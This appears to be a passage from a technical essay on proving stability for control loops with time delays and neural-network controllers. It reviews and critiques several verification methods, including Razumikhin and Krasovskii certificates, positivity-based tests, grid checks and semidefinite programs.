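Predicting the next τ seconds now requires the value of x at every instant of the last τ seconds. Those values form a curve, and no finite list of numbers can describe every possible curve, so the state is infinite-dimensional.

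A computer can store only samples of the curve, and sampling it more finely adds axes to a grid over the histories.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only constant starting histories, in which the system rested at one point until time zero. Such a history has one number per state variable, however long the delay. Their program covers the possible starting points with balls, simulates a trajectory from each centre, and widens it enough to contain every trajectory from that ball, allowing for numerical error. If the result is inconclusive, the program tries again with smaller balls. The proof covers a limited time span and does not apply to a system that was already moving at the start.

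### Lyapunov functions and the Razumikhin condition

A certificate can cover all histories without listing them. For systems without delays, the standard certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which, like stored energy, is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If V falls along every trajectory, the system approaches the equilibrium.

Delays interfere with this argument because, as Ren, Jungers and Dimarogonas (2022) note, V no longer has to fall all the time. Take

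x′(t) = −2x(t) + x(t − τ)

with V = |x|. This system is stable for any delay. But if x is 0 now and was 1 τ seconds ago, then x′(t) = 1 and V rises.

The Razumikhin condition requires V to fall only when its current value is large compared with the recent past. For some p slightly greater than 1, V must fall whenever

V(x(t − s)) ≤ p·V(x(t)) for all s between 0 and τ.

In the example, let p = 1.5. When the condition holds, the delayed term is at most 1.5|x(t)|, while the other term pulls x towards zero at a rate of 2|x(t)|. So |x| falls at a rate of at least 0.5|x(t)|, whatever the delay.

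This is enough to prove stability because |x| changes continuously. To exceed its highest value over the last τ seconds, |x| would first have to equal it. At that moment the condition holds, so |x| is falling. Because p is greater than 1, the recent maximum must also shrink over time.

Another option is a Krasovskii functional, which adds the stored past to V:

W = |x(t)| + ∫ |x(s)| ds, with the integral running from t − τ to t.

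The integral contains the values that have yet to act on the system. As a past value acts, it leaves the integral, and the two effects cancel:

W′ ≤ −2|x(t)| + |x(t − τ)| + |x(t)| − |x(t − τ)| = −|x(t)|

Mazenc and Malisoff compare Krasovskii functionals with Razumikhin functions in *Extension of Razumikhin's Theorem for Time-Varying Systems with Delay*. A Krasovskii functional takes a whole curve as input. A Razumikhin function takes only a finite list of numbers, but the required decrease can be hard to achieve.

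### A test that does not depend on the delay

Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, apply a Krasovskii functional to loops with a neural controller. In the version with one delay, the loop is

x′(t) = A₀x(t) + A₁x(t − τ) + BΦ(Cx(t − τ)).

Here x is the vector of state variables, and Φ is a feedforward network that maps the delayed output y = Cx(t − τ) to the control input. The network uses the output from only one past moment, but the state of the loop at time t is still the whole curve of x from t − τ to t.

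The method replaces the network with a sector bound, a pair of linear functions that enclose it:

γ₁y ≤ Φ(y) ≤ γ₂y for every y in a given box.

To find γ₁ and γ₂, the software uses interval arithmetic to calculate the range of each neuron's weighted sum. It then encloses the activation function between two lines through the origin. For a sum z between 0.5 and 1, for example, tanh z lies between 0.762z and 0.924z. The software combines these lines layer by layer to bound the whole network. Montazeri and Siami trained a network with one input and one output to imitate a conventional controller. For y between 0 and 4.5, its output lies between −3y and −2.44y.

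The proof also requires the loop to be a positive system, one whose state variables never become negative if they start at zero or above. The amounts of liquid in a set of connected tanks behave this way. In a positive system, an upper limit on the network's output gives an upper limit on every later state. The test has two parts:

- The off-diagonal entries of A₀ and all entries of B, C and A₁ + Bγ₁C must be zero or positive, which keeps the state from becoming negative.
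- Every eigenvalue of H = A₀ + A₁ + Bγ₂C must have a negative real part.

If both hold, the loop is exponentially stable for every delay, provided that the history is nonnegative and y stays in the range of the sector bound. Neither part contains the delay, so a longer delay requires no extra calculation.

In Montazeri and Siami's example with three state variables, each row of A₀ sums to −5, every entry of A₁ is 3, and B and C consist of ones. Without the controller, each row of A₀ + A₁ sums to 4 and the system is unstable. With the controller, the upper limit on each delayed entry drops to 3 − 2.44 = 0.56, and each row of H sums to −5 + 1.68 = −3.32. For a matrix with equal row sums and no negative off-diagonal entries, the row sum is the eigenvalue with the largest real part, so the loop passes. It still passes when every entry of A₀ and A₁ can be up to 0.5 higher, which raises the row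 sum of H to at most −0.32.

They defer to earlier work on which trajectories stay within the sector bound's range, but a short argument is enough for this example. Suppose all three variables have stayed between 0 and 1.5, so y is at most 4.5. If one of them reached 1.5, its rate of change would be at most −3.32 × 1.5, so it would fall again.

The test took about 5×10⁻⁵ seconds. For comparison, Montazeri and Siami adapted an existing method based on semidefinite programs, which stores values for every step of a delay. With three state variables and one control input, a delay of 7 steps adds 28 stored values. Solving the program then means finding a 31 × 31 symmetric matrix, which has 496 independent entries. A delay of 70 steps would require 40,186 independent entries. This growth is polynomial and far slower than a grid's, but the program must be solved again whenever the delay changes.

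They ran the program for a delay of 0.7 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds and for a delay of 0.07 seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds, so each delay was 7 steps long. It certified one of these loops in 2.22 seconds, about 40,000 times as long as the new test took, and could not certify the other. The difference in speed is convincing, but one small system and one adaptation of the older method are weaker evidence of which loops semidefinite programs can certify in general.

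The method is fast, but few loops qualify. A₁ + Bγ₁C must have no negative entries, so the controller can cancel the effect of a delayed state but cannot reverse it. In the example, this requires γ₁ to be at least −3, which the network only just achieves. A₀ must also be stable on its own, because the delayed terms can only increase the state.

The test therefore rejects x′(t) = −x(t − τ), which is stable for delays of up to π/2 (about 1.57) seconds. No test that ignores the length of the delay could accept this system, because longer delays make it unstable. Many mechanical systems fail the test even without a delay. For example, a stretched spring slows the mass attached to it, which puts a negative entry off the diagonal. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* makes the same criticism and proposes a method that does not require positivity.

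### A grid over reachable histories

That method is for groups of connected subsystems, such as vehicles in a platoon, that receive their neighbours' states up to τ_max time steps late. Each subsystem i has its own function V_i, a small neural network. The Razumikhin condition holds for i if no recent value of V_i, or of a neighbour's function, exceeds p times the current V_i. In that case the next value must satisfy

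V_i(x_i(k+1)) ≤ Σ γ_ij V_j(x_j(k)) + ψ‖d_i(k)‖.

The sum runs over the subsystem and its neighbours, and d_i is an outside disturbance. The gains γ_ij for each subsystem add up to at most 1 − ε, so the largest V in the group should shrink by a fixed factor at each step, apart from the effect of disturbances, regardless of the number of subsystems.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the functions, the gains and the controllers on 30,000 simulated trajectories of 50 time steps each.
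2. Starting from a given set of histories, calculate which histories the system can reach at each of the next 50 steps.
3. Lay a grid with a spacing of 0.05 over these histories. At every grid point, check that either the Razumikhin condition fails or V_i decreases as required.
4. Near the equilibrium, where every V is at most R = 0.15, use a spacing of 0.01 and check the decrease at every point.
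5. If any point fails, add it to the training data and start again.

As with the fuel gauge, the inequalities must hold with a margin, based on a Lipschitz constant, that covers the space between grid points.

The paper tests the method on a platoon of automated and human-driven vehicles, a formation of drones, and a microgrid of power inverters. It gives no unit for the run times, but they are presumably in seconds, since the time limit was five hours.

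| System | Subsystems | Delay up to 1 step | Delay up to 5 steps | Without reuse, 1 step | Without reuse, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 10 | 385 | 372 | 4,753 | 4,635 |
| Platoon | 50 | 377 | 380 | over 5 hours | over 5 hours |
| Drones | 10 | 1,114 | 1,243 | 11,295 | 10,868 |
| Drones | 50 | 1,044 | 1,106 | over 5 hours | over 5 hours |
| Microgrid | 6 | 1,998 | 1,970 | 8,931 | 8,853 |
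| Microgrid | 50 | 1,999 | 1,961 | over 5 hours | over 5 hours |

"Reuse" means that subsystems with the same dynamics, delays and arrangement of neighbours share one function, so the program checks only one of them. It therefore took no longer for 50 vehicles than for 10. Without reuse, the program took about 475 seconds per vehicle, which would come to 6.6 hours for 50. Without restricting the grid to reachable histories, it never finished within the time limit.

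The grid for one subsystem has

(τ_max + 1)·Σn_j + n_d

axes, where n_j is the number of state variables of the subsystem or neighbour j, and n_d is the number of disturbance variables. A vehicle that reads its own spacing and speed and those of the vehicle ahead has 4 variables. That makes 8 axes for a delay of one step and 24 for five steps, not counting disturbances, which the tests set to zero. A single grid for 50 vehicles with a five-step delay would need 600 axes.

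The number of grid points no longer grows with the size of the platoon, but it still grows exponentially with the delay. With ten grid values per axis, a one-step delay requires 10⁸ points and a five-step delay requires 10²⁴. At 20 million points a second, the first check would take five seconds and the second 1.6 billion years. Restricting the grid to reachable histories leaves fewer values on each axis, as the limit on a signal's rate of change did for the filter, but every delayed value still has its own axis. The method also records the reachable values of each subsystem at each delay separately, so the grid includes combinations of values that could never occur.

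The run times in the table do not fit this growth. Even with two grid values per axis, increasing the delay from one step to five would multiply the number of points for a vehicle by 65,536, yet the times hardly changed. Either the reachable ranges were narrower than a grid step on nearly all the added axes, or the program checked fewer histories than the proof requires. The paper does not report the number of grid points.

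### Where the proof breaks down

There is also an error in the theorem behind the method. The Razumikhin argument relies on V passing through its recent maximum before it can exceed it. In discrete time, V can jump over the maximum in a single step, and the theorem puts no limit on the next value when the condition fails. Two identical subsystems that read each other's previous value are enough to show the problem:

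x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k) + 5 max(0, |x₂(k−1)| − 1.2|x₁(k)|)

The equation for x₂ is the same with the subscripts exchanged. Let V = |x| and p = 1.2. Whenever the Razumikhin condition holds, the last term is zero and V halves, so the system meets all the theorem's requirements. But if both subsystems were at 1 one step ago and are at 0 now, their next values are 5, 2.5, 11.25, 5.6 and 25.3, and the peaks keep growing. An additional check would fix this by requiring the next V to be lower than the recent maximum by a fixed factor when the condition fails. The program could run this check at the same grid points.

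The check near the equilibrium has a different problem. Every V is zero at the equilibrium and cannot go lower, so V cannot decrease by the required margin from a grid point close to it. The successful runs therefore cannot have used this check exactly as the paper states it. Proving that V stays below R would be enough, and would leave room for a margin. The grid for this check would also need axes for the neighbours' delayed values, which the paper leaves out even though the next state depends on them.

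Finally, the 50-step limit is too short for the chosen settings. The paper assumes that V shrinks by 5% per step, but with p = 1.01 its formula guarantees at most 0.5% for a one-step delay and 0.17% for a five-step delay. At those rates, the same total decrease would take about 520 and 1,550 steps, respectively. The tests also took their reachable histories from simulations, which can miss some. The experiments are therefore better read as evidence that the trained functions usually behave well than as a deterministic verification of these systems.

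### Steering by recorded histories

In *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees*, Jang, Chang and colleagues (2026) prove a different property for systems in NARX form. Their controller brings the output to within a distance δ of zero after a finite number of steps and keeps it there. The system's equation is unknown, and the controller learns from recorded inputs and outputs. It uses kernel interpolation, which fits a smooth function through data points, instead of a neural network.

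The controller looks for a recorded history close to the current one and aims for the output that followed that recorded history. If the two are close enough, a Lipschitz argument limits how far the next history can be from the recorded successor. This gives each recorded history a ball of nearby histories from which the controller can reliably repeat the recorded step. The software starts with a set of histories whose latest output is within δ of zero and works backwards, collecting the balls that lead into that set, then the balls that lead into those, and so on. If the balls that lead into the first set also cover it, the output can stay within δ of zero forever.

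For a system with one input and one output, a history consists of the last n outputs and n − 1 inputs, or 2n − 1 numbers. The number of balls needed grows exponentially with this dimension. In the paper's numerical example, the constants allow the distance between two histories to grow about elevenfold in one step. To guarantee that the next history is within r of a recorded successor, the current history must therefore be within about r/11 of a recorded one. Covering a ball of radius r with balls of radius r/11 takes at least 11²ⁿ⁻¹ balls, which is 1,331 for n = 2 and about 6×10¹⁹ for n = 10.

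The example has n = 2 and only 280 data points, too few for a tight guarantee. The software tried values of δ up to 3, although the output always lies between −1 and 1. The simulated outputs settled close to zero, so the controller performed much better than the proof guaranteed.

In a second test, on an inverted pendulum with 1,200 data points, Jang and colleagues set the growth factor to 1.005. Their formula gives a growth factor of at least 3 for this system, so the guarantee does not apply to that test. The proof also assumes noise-free measurements and known Lipschitz constants for the system and its inverse.

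### Following pairs of trajectories

Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, compare two trajectories of a feedback loop that consists of a linear system, a feedforward network and an uncertain component described by quadratic inequalities. If their test succeeds, any two trajectories without outside disturbances converge to each other, wherever they start. The test also gives an upper limit on the incremental gain, which measures how much a difference between two disturbances can change the output.

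The full test is a semidefinite program with a row for every neuron, so a network with 60 layers of 50 neurons contributes 3,000 rows. Wang and colleagues reduce this by processing the layers one at a time and summarising all but the last in a few matrices. The reduced program has 100 rows for the last two layers, plus the rows for the rest of the loop.

On a system with one state variable and a 60-layer network, the full program gave an upper bound of 6.41 on the gain, and the reduced program gave 6.46. A simpler method that describes the whole network by its Lipschitz constant gave 7.14. At 80 layers, the full program ran out of memory on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. With a faster but looser way of processing the layers, the reduced program gave a bound of 6.92 for a 5,000-layer network.

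Wang and colleagues mention delays as one of the effects that the uncertain component can represent, but none of their experiments includes one. A network that reads a window could also fit into this framework without an uncertain component, because a delay line only moves numbers from one place to the next. That is a linear operation, so a designer could treat the delay line as part of the linear system. A window of 200 readings would then add about 200 rows to the program instead of 200 axes to a grid. It is an open question whether the resulting limits would be tight enough to be useful.

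Trajectories can converge to each other without the loop settling down. Wang and colleagues construct a loop that passes the test, but its trajectories never approach a fixed point because the uncertain component keeps changing. If one trajectory converges to a point, all the others must converge to it too. A loop with a known equilibrium always has such a trajectory, the one that stays at the equilibrium.
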